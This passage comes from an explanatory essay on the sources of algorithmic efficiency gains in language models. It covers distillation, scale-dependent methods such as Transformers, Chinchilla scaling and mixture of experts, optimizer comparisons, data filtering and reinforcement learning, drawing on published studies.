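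A commenter on the post objected that distillation should produce only a one-time gain. Small models get much better when developers first use it, but after that, each new generation should improve about as much as the large models do. The commenter guessed, for example, that Gemini 3 Flash improved on Gemini 2.5 Flash about as much as Gemini 3 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If so, distillation adds no further gain unless the method itself improves, which would count as ordinary algorithmic progress.

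Byrnes answered with an example in which Alice distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob later distils the better Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two small models could get the same scores, because Bob's better teacher makes up for his smaller student. The commenter agreed that a better teacher could improve a student of fixed size, but saw this largely as an improvement in data.

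The commenter and Byrnes can both be right. Suppose the best model's score rises by 10 points a year, and each halving of a distilled model's size lowers its score by 5 points. A year of frontier progress then makes up for two halvings, so the size needed for a given score falls by three quarters every year. This happens without any improvement in distillation, and the gap between a distilled model of fixed size and the frontier stays the same. The commenter is right about that gap, and Byrnes is right about the cost of reaching a given score, which *The Price of Progress* measures.

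It is harder to work out how much of the improvement in small models comes from their teachers. Better data and training recipes might have improved small models almost as much without a teacher. To find out, a developer would have to train the same small model twice with current methods, once with a frontier teacher and once without, and repeat the comparison every year.

The public record has a case close to that of Alice and Bob. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 62 on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. In May, DeepSeek released a model a quarter of that size, with 8 billion parameters, that was distilled from an updated R1 and scored 61. But the teacher wasn't the only thing that had changed, because the new student was built on Qwen3 and the old one on the earlier Qwen2.5. LG's 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE Deep had also scored 62.6 in March, before the updated R1 came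 out. The new teacher may have helped DeepSeek's small model, but a model of that size could evidently reach the score without it.

Other evidence suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. Epoch AI notes that some studies of training compute tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes three design techniques that helped DeepSeek-V3 become the best open pre-trained model of its time, with a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. DeepSeek-V3's advantage came from its more efficient design rather than from distilling Llama 3.

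A better teacher also helps only up to a point. Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond it, improving the teacher makes the student worse because the student can no longer imitate it well, a problem they call the capacity gap. A developer can use a weaker teacher instead, but then the student gains nothing from further progress at the frontier. Byrnes's mechanism should therefore work best for medium-sized students and weaken for very small ones. *Keeping up with the GPTs* says it would be surprising if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

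### Knowing that it can be done

Small models could follow the frontier even if nobody could use a frontier model's outputs. Before a breakthrough, a company doesn't know whether years of work on a problem will produce a solution. Once someone else succeeds, the company knows that a solution exists and often roughly what kind, so it can put more people on the problem and drop unpromising approaches. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile.

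Its best example comes from biology. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was far more accurate than earlier programs. Within seven months, a small academic team had built its own system, RoseTTAFold, knowing the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not its detailed architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute.

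Similarly, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months of o1. R1 may have taken about a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI's writer has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, most of the delay before a rival's release comes from training, testing and business decisions, and very little from working out the idea.

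This effect supports the view that the frontier leads, but less strongly than distillation does, because it depends on who succeeds first, and that doesn't have to be the company with the largest model. The speedrun's results with Muon gave developers of much larger models a reason to try the optimizer. Large companies also read the academic literature and can copy small companies too.

### If the frontier stopped

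On this view, if frontier models stopped improving, small models would keep improving for a while, because developers would still be distilling the best available teachers and working out how others had built them. Going by Epoch AI's lags, models that fit on a gaming GPU might have about a year of catching up left. Progress would then slow sharply, and small models would level off somewhere below the frontier. In the arithmetic above, the size needed for a given score would stop falling, because the frontier would no longer gain the points that offset the loss from each halving.

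If small models lead instead, developers would keep finding better methods in cheap experiments even with the frontier stalled. Small models would therefore keep improving, and anyone who used those methods in a large model would advance the frontier again.

Even if distillation is the main cause of progress in small models, that progress might not level off completely after a halt at the frontier. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student ended up with a lower loss than its teacher. A small model can also learn by trial and error after distillation, and developers could get better at distilling. But if small models kept improving at their old pace for several years after the halt, it would be very hard to explain their progress by distillation.

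A milder version of the test could happen while the frontier keeps advancing. Companies could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Outsiders would then have no new teacher models, while the companies went on distilling small models of their own. If distillation matters as much as Byrnes thinks, the outsiders' small models should fall behind the companies'.

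## The view that the order depends on scale

On a third view, neither small models nor frontier models always lead, because the share of compute a method saves can depend on scale. If a method saves the same share in every model, a developer can find it in a small experiment and use it at any scale. If its savings grow with compute, it matters most at the frontier, and small models may never get much from it. If its savings shrink with compute, it helps small models but not large ones.

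The main evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who wanted to explain a figure that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated from the records of hundreds of language models that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their method gives a total but doesn't show which inventions produced it.

### Adding up the small improvements

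Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that test how much worse a working system gets when one part is replaced. They used a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Models with that loss are very weak. They predict the next token only as well as a model that always narrows it to 200 equally likely options.

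| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of SGD, a simpler one | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer formula inside each block (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler kind of normalization (RMSNorm instead of layer normalization) | 1.09 |
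| A different schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017. The Transformer reached the same loss with 7.9 times less compute. Multiplying all the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, including mixture of experts, better training text and better tokenization. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other papers that these add less than another factor of 10. All the improvements together therefore give less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained. Either the estimate of 22,000 was far too high, or some of the improvements raise efficiency much more in large models.

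### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. A Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones, so it can process a whole passage at once during training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) points out that processing passages this way makes good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length.

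To find out whether the Transformer's advantage changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They then fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here C is the training compute, 1.9 is the loss floor for this text, and A and α are fitted constants. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the gap between the loss and the floor by 19 per cent for a Transformer and 14 per cent for an LSTM.

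The effect of that small difference grows with compute. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Between those two points, the Transformer's compute rises from about 10¹⁵ to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Extending the curves to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain from this switch at 60. Sanderson and colleagues estimated it at 20 to 50, using the translation results in the paper that introduced the Transformer. The three methods give answers of the same order of magnitude, which is some reason to trust the curves up to that level of compute.

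The same test gave a very different result for the improvements made after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained the network with four older components, which the modern Transformer had beaten by a factor of only 1.33, at the same range of sizes. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and switching to the older SGD optimizer also changed the exponent little. They therefore treat these gains as scale-invariant. That is only approximately true, since a difference of 0.004 in the exponent would roughly double the gain, from 1.3 to 2.7, over seven tenfold increases in compute, though it would still be tiny compared with the gain from the Transformer itself.

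### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. People call this rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained with it.

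Gundlach and colleagues compared the rules mathematically, without training any models. They assumed that the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues was correct, calculated the loss a developer would get by following each rule, and converted the difference in loss into a difference in compute.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules nearly agree. Kaplan's gives a model with about 270 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, and Chinchilla's gives 230 million parameters and 7 billion tokens. At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. At this larger scale, the Kaplan model has a loss of about 2.1 and the Chinchilla model about 2.0. A developer following Chinchilla's rule could reach the 2.1 loss with about a seventh of the compute.

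The gain first falls and then rises with scale. The formula gives a factor of about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 1.0 at 10¹⁹, 1.8 at 10²¹ and 7 at 10²³. Anyone testing Kaplan's rule at 10¹⁹ FLOP would therefore have found almost no error in it.

This may be why the mistake lasted two years. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it did little harm until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a series of very expensive runs. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models that Kaplan and colleagues tested. They also traced it to a way of counting parameters that left out the ones storing the vocabulary, and to a warm-up period that was the same length for every model.

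The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. For many models, nobody outside the company knows what rule the developers followed.

### The total, and its earlier versions

To turn these gains into a history, Gundlach and colleagues matched them to the compute that notable models used each year, which grew about 4.1-fold annually and reached roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. At that level, the total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360. It has three parts:

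- a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule
- a factor of 3.7 from switching to Chinchilla's rule
- a factor of about 2.6 from everything else, mostly mixture of experts, which they count as a constant gain of 2

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total. The other improvements, which are the kind that a steady stream of small discoveries would produce, make up 12 per cent.

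The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. Better tokenizers might add a factor of 1.68 and better data up to 3, which would bring the total to about 17,000, but Gundlach and colleagues consider those estimates too uncertain to include. They also follow the average notable model, which used far less compute than the best ones. If their curves hold at higher compute, the gain at the frontier was larger.

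An earlier version of the same research gave different totals, 6,930 by 2023 and 21,400 by 2025. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still has the first figure, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the second. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, from the researchers' own laboratory, puts the share of the two big changes at 91 per cent. The revision halved the total for 2023 but hardly changed that share.

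Forethought uses the older figures to show how much of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute. If developers had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain by 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the improvement would have come from the switch to Transformers. Slow progress in small models also fits the rate Gundlach later found in the NanoGPT speedrun.

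### The same models, two rates of progress

If gains depend on scale, the speed of progress depends on which old method you compare the new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who builds a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same design but more compute each time. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps widening. Measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the models remain twice as efficient throughout, so the growth rate is zero.

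Both rates are correct, but only the second matches what most people mean by algorithmic progress, since nobody in the example invents anything. Byrnes makes the same point with a simpler case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. A study that measured progress against LSTMs would record a tenfold improvement over those seven years, or almost 40 per cent a year, even if every developer had used the same Transformer throughout.

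The choice of baseline also affects comparisons of small models with large ones. Algorithms have improved much faster for large models than for small ones when measured against LSTMs, but most of that difference disappears when the baseline is the dense Transformers of a few years ago. A study could therefore find that frontier models are gaining efficiency faster than small ones when the only change is that frontier developers are using more compute.

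### What a test on small models can miss

A hypothetical example shows why someone working with small models might overlook a valuable method. Suppose method A has a gain of 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the gain grows 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Method B has a gain of 3 at every scale. Method B has the larger gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but after seven tenfold increases, at 10²⁵ FLOP, method A's gain is 2 × 1.5⁷, or about 34.

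| Training compute (FLOP) | Method A (invented) | Method B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.9 | 3 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.3 | 3 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 3 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3 | 3 |
| 10²² | 10 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 3 |

A researcher who tried method A at 10¹⁶ FLOP would find it slightly worse than the old method and drop it. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly the scale of a speedrun entry, it would help, but less than method B. At 10²⁵ FLOP, its efficiency gain is eleven times as large as method B's.

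The researcher could discover this by testing at several scales and looking for a trend. But between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, method A's gain rises only from about 1.6 to 2. A badly chosen learning rate could easily hide a difference that small.

The Transformer was much easier to spot than method A. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, it was already far ahead of the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. If you extend their curves downwards, the two designs would only draw level at around 10¹³ FLOP, far too little to train anything useful. The growth in the Transformer's advantage was also visible in small models, since the final experiments took only three days on eight GPUs. But Gundlach and colleagues knew what they were looking for, unlike a researcher in 2017.

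The Transformer's first appearance also doesn't fit the view that frontier advances come first. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, while the best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. The larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and roughly matched a combination of several models that had taken 1.2 × 10²¹. So a method whose benefits grow with scale was first shown to work in models that took little compute by the standards of the day. The later gains from scale went to developers who could do the largest training runs.

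### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson and colleagues proposed a similar division a few months before Gundlach and colleagues published their first version. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at high compute but helps little or even does some harm at low compute.

The paper's compute-dependent group contains the Transformer, mixture of experts, and two ways of making attention more efficient, sparse attention and multi-query attention. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, which helps most when the text is very long. The compute-independent group contains layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, which runs the standard attention calculation faster on a GPU.

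Sanderson and colleagues tested some of these techniques at two model sizes. The compute-independent techniques helped at both sizes, while the compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. This is the pattern they predicted, but the tests did not show a large gain from the compute-dependent techniques. For evidence of large gains, they relied on other people's published results.

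Josephson, one of the researchers on the project, went further and estimated that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of efficiency gains so far, mostly through the Transformer and methods built on it. If the most valuable methods look unpromising in small models, companies with a lot of compute have an advantage in finding them as well as in using them. He also concluded that, without more compute for experiments, AI systems doing AI research could not speed up progress as much as some people expect.

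Tom Davidson, a critic whom Josephson quotes, objected that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments, and noted that progress hadn't slowed even though few developers can afford training runs at the largest scale. Josephson agreed this was a fair point but replied that "small" now means something different at the leading companies. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small compared with training GPT-4, yet it uses far more compute than most academics can get. Such mid-sized runs may be enough to reveal a compute-dependent gain.

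This reply weakens the case that advances at the frontier come first. If mid-sized runs are enough, companies can still test a method in models well below the frontier, though not as small as a speedrun model, before using it in their best one. Sanderson and colleagues classify an advance by the scale at which its main benefits appear, and they similarly allow that researchers may often discover compute-dependent advances in smaller experiments.

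Forethought gives a different reason to expect discoveries to follow compute. A new method that gives a 5 per cent improvement is hard to distinguish from a well-tuned version of the old one, and a researcher can miss the gain because of one poorly chosen setting. If the improvement grows to a hundredfold at larger scale, even a poor implementation will reveal it. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a badly built first version would still beat an LSTM by a huge margin at today's scale. On this argument, more compute at the frontier makes some methods much easier to find, and small models would get them afterwards, if they benefited at all.

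Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, while Sanderson and colleagues put it at about 7 and consider it compute-dependent. Forethought cites two later papers that estimate larger gains that grow with compute. If those estimates are right, the scale-dependent share of past progress is higher than 88 per cent.

### The long extrapolation

The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula. Their total for 2023 applies to models with about 65,000 times as much compute. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter calls this extrapolation heroic, since the scale-dependence could itself change with scale. The curves might bend somewhere between 20 million and 20 billion parameters, and nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check.

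Gundlach and colleagues tested how much a small error in the curves would change the total for 2023. When they made the difference between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without holding any measured point fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also moved the curves away from the data they were fitted to.

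The two big changes still made up most of the total in every case, so the evidence is much stronger for the claim that a few scale-dependent changes dominate than for any particular number.

Random noise is unlikely to cause an error of that size, because the exponents differ by 0.026 and the statistical uncertainty in each is at most 0.001. Poor tuning is a more serious worry. Developers have spent years learning how to train larger and larger Transformers, while very few people have tried this with LSTMs. A single setting can matter a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9.

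They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one. But they tuned with short runs that used only 5 per cent of the recommended amount of text. They also followed a 2017 recipe in which the LSTM learns from connections across at most 32 tokens, while the Transformers learned from passages of 128 tokens. If better settings closed a quarter of the gap between the exponents, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485.

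### Data and later training

Gundlach and colleagues used a single collection of web text, so their experiments can't show what better data contributes. The experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) can measure this because it scores models on ten fairly easy tests instead of by loss. For each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

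At that scale, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave only a 3.7-fold gain. Using both gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold gain you would get by multiplying the two. Gundlach and colleagues left out the contribution from data, which is large. But even if you include the full factor of 12 in their total for 2023, the two scale-dependent changes still make up about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. This calculation is rough because the two studies cover different years and measure performance differently.

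Gains from data may also shrink with scale. The researchers who ran the data experiment suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little room to store what they learn, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer training a very large model would have to repeat it many times. Better filtering could therefore improve small models quickly without improving frontier models. The researchers haven't tested this at larger scales, where they think some improvements in training recipes, such as those that keep long runs stable, may matter more.

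Recent history also suggests that scale-dependent methods aren't the whole explanation. Epoch AI's newsletter describes a year in which capabilities improved although training compute hardly grew. A method whose gain rises only with compute can't explain that improvement. Better data is a more likely cause.

Researchers know even less about the later stages of training, in which models practise on tasks, and neither group tested them. Forethought suspects that the gains from this practice also grow with scale, partly because a small model that almost never solves a problem has few successes to learn from. It cites several papers in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones, but considers the evidence inconclusive. Nobody has measured how these gains change with compute.

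## Whether gains found in small models hold in large ones

Experiments on small models are a good guide to the frontier only if the gains hold as models grow. Researchers have tested several techniques at a range of model sizes. As size increased, the gains grew, stayed level, shrank or turned into losses, depending on the technique and sometimes on who tested it.

### Mixture of experts

In their history of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues assigned mixture of experts a constant twofold gain. Two teams that measured the gain found it was larger and grew with compute.

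Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran over 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters and fitted one scaling law to mixtures of experts and another to dense models. According to these laws, a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, which is far more than they used to train any model, the dense model should need over 40 times as much.

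In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found smaller gains. They measured the gain between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For a design that uses about 3 per cent of its experts for each token, their formula predicts a gain of just over 7-fold at 10²² FLOP. The formula implies that the gain rises about 1.26-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, so at 10²⁰ FLOP it would be about 4.5-fold, less than a quarter of the other team's estimate for the same compute.

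Tian and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. The other team used a sparser design, activating one expert in 64 instead of one in 32, and sparser designs are more efficient. It also measured the size of experts differently, so the two teams tested different ranges of sizes. Finally, it used the same hyperparameters throughout, while Tian and colleagues chose new ones for each level of compute. Fixed hyperparameters can suit one kind of model better than the other, which would distort the measured gain.

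To check their prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion parameters in use and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The dense model took about seven times as much compute, but the two models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The mixture of experts averaged 45.5 on a large set of tests and the dense model 44.0, although the dense model did much better on one set of reasoning problems (48.0 against 35.7). This is good support for the formula at that scale, but it comes from only one pair of models.

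In 2022, Clark and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that dense models would overtake mixtures of experts at very large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this result to training every model on the same 130 billion tokens. A mixture of experts needs more text before it outperforms a dense model, so the fixed amount held it back more as the models grew. In the test by Tian and colleagues, the dense model also learned faster at first. The technique's advantage can therefore seem to shrink or grow with size, depending on whether researchers train larger models on more text.

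A gain that grows with compute would also raise the estimate of past progress. The average notable model used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, and replacing the constant 2 with a 7 at that level would raise the total gain from 3,360 to about 12,000, much closer to the 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. The higher estimate is probably too generous, because it assumes that models in 2023 used a design as efficient as the one Tian and colleagues arrived at in 2025.

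### Optimizers

The evidence on optimizers is more contested. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, including Muon, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured each rival's speedup by how many tokens of text AdamW would need to match its loss. For example, if Muon reached a certain loss after 20 billion tokens and AdamW needed 26 billion, Muon's speedup would be 1.3.

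"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" found that many published gains came from comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Where a paper claimed a twofold gain over this baseline, tuning AdamW better might have produced the same gain.

The best speedup over a well-tuned AdamW was 1.4 times, in the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters it was about 1.1 times, and Muon's average test score was no better than AdamW's (66.98 against 67.15). Curves fitted to these results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. These results suggest that a gain that looks useful in a small model disappears well before models reach frontier size.

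But the largest models may not have had equally good hyperparameters. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly for the best ones in models of up to 520 million parameters, then extrapolated them to 1.2 billion. They checked the extrapolation with a full search at that size, but only for AdamW.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that poor settings explained the shrinking gains. They worked out versions of muP for Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, and made weight decay inversely proportional to the model's width. All three optimizers then kept a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers didn't adjust the settings correctly for model size, the speedup quickly vanished.

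| Test | Model sizes | Muon's gain in the smallest models | Muon's gain in the largest models | Settings for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | about 2 | about 2 | matched to the size of AdamW's adjustments |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.1 | extrapolated from searches on smaller models |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 | about 1.4 | converted with muP |

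Small tuning errors matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Qiu and colleagues note that the exponent relating loss to compute can be as low as 0.05, so a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40 per cent in estimated compute. At that exponent, gains of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by only about 1.2 per cent in loss, which a slightly wrong learning rate could explain.

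A later test, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), also found a gain that stays about the same as models grow. It fitted separate scaling curves to AdamW and Muon and found almost the same exponent for both, with AdamW needing 1.55 times as much compute as Muon. So the evidence that gains shrink with scale is weaker than it first seemed, although all of these tests used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

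At larger sizes, the evidence mostly favours Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* finds that SOAP and Muon both beat AdamW on a dense model with 8 billion parameters, contrary to what Wen and colleagues' curves predicted for a model of about that size. That prediction, however, was for training on about 20 tokens per parameter, while NVIDIA used at least a trillion tokens, or 125 per parameter.

NVIDIA also tested batches (the text a model processes before each adjustment) of up to 100 million tokens. Models trained with AdamW did worse with batches that large, while those trained with Muon or SOAP kept learning well. Essential AI had found the same advantage in smaller models. The largest training runs use the largest batches, and a small experiment with small batches would not show this advantage.

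However, a setting that works in small models can work less well in larger ones. Muon's five rounds of arithmetic raise a direction's strength from 0.001 to about 0.47, not far below the others, but from 0.0001 to only about 0.05. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) shows that the strengths going into this arithmetic get smaller as models get larger, across models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The decline is mild in most layers, where the speedrun's version should remain accurate enough. For much larger models, the paper recommends choosing the arithmetic separately for each layer.

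The answer also depends on whether we compare optimizers after equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on the language models with equal training time, because the standard version of Muon spent over half of that time on its own calculations. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds something similar in much larger diffusion models, which people mostly use to generate images and video. In models with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. Better software could remove much of this delay, so these results don't show that Muon's advantage per step shrinks as models get larger.

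### Filtering the training text

Developers usually discard most of the web pages they collect and train on the rest. This filtering helps small models a great deal, but Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough compute it makes models worse.

Researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half the text and the strictest kept 2.1 per cent. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, for much longer than usual, and tested the models on cleaner text.

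With 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered sample did worse than those trained on the five filtered versions, and it seemed unlikely ever to catch up with four of them. With 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered sample gave better results than training on any of the five filtered versions, once the models had trained for long enough.

One reason is that the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a long training run repeats hundreds of times, while bad text at least gives the model something new. Another is that a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without forgetting the good. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding web pages with their words in random order. The extra pages made the smallest model worse, but most amounts of them eventually made the 330-million-parameter model better than the original sample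 alone did. A model can still learn that France and Paris are related from a page that mentions both, even if the page's sentences make no sense.

Filtering may still help frontier developers, because the more text there is, the more compute it takes before training on the unfiltered version gives better results. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Extending this trend to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pre-training runs (5 × 10²⁶). However, that version of Common Crawl is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample, and they tested only dense models, without any later training.

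The best filter for training data could change with the amount of training. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested three filters on models that learn from images and captions. With little training, the strictest filter worked best and the loosest worked worst. With 20 times as much training, the order reversed. A developer who chose a filter using small models and kept it for a large one could therefore throw away text that the large model would have learned from.

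### Seven years of recipes and text

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests much more than filtering. It pairs seven recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven collections of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained each of the 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also trained models at four other levels of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, to see how scores rose with compute.

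The 12.0-fold gain from data at 10¹⁹ FLOP equals 1.51-fold a year, and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes equals 1.24-fold a year. Together, data and recipes gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year. The researchers consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. However, the savings in compute overlapped much more than the effects on scores did.

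Some results suggest that rankings of datasets could change with scale. The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because its medical papers and legal opinions were little help on the ten fairly easy tests. The researchers expect the Pile to win in larger runs because OpenWebText is so small. Training a model on as much text as Kimi K2 was trained on would take about 1,700 passes through OpenWebText.

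Mohri and colleagues' results support the researchers' suspicion that the overall gain from data shrinks with scale. Strict filtering is especially a disadvantage for frontier developers, because they sometimes train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as Chinchilla's rule recommends. They do this to get a smaller model that costs less to run.

The researchers argue that many recipe changes, by contrast, were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible. A change that keeps training stable, or keeps the chips from running out of memory, brings little benefit in a small model that didn't have those problems. Kimi K2's safeguard against high attention scores is a good example.

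This argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Data contributed over three times as much as recipes in models trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and judged by those ten tests, but the balance could be quite different at the frontier. The most useful training text might also be different for tests of coding or problem-solving, even in small models.

### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, models usually practise on tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks their answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Forethought expects this to work badly in small models because they succeed too rarely to learn much, an argument that is easy to quantify.

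Suppose a model tries each problem 16 times. If it succeeds on one attempt in ten, it will solve a problem at least once 81 per cent of the time. If it succeeds on one attempt in a thousand, the figure is 1.6 per cent, and nearly all of the compute used on its attempts produces no learning. A modest difference in ability could therefore make a large difference to how much a model gains from practice.

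But this explains why a model needs some minimum ability for a given set of problems, not some minimum size. A developer can give a small model easier problems first, or train it on a larger model's solutions, until it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. Small models might then benefit from reinforcement learning too, though the second method requires a larger model that can already solve the problems.

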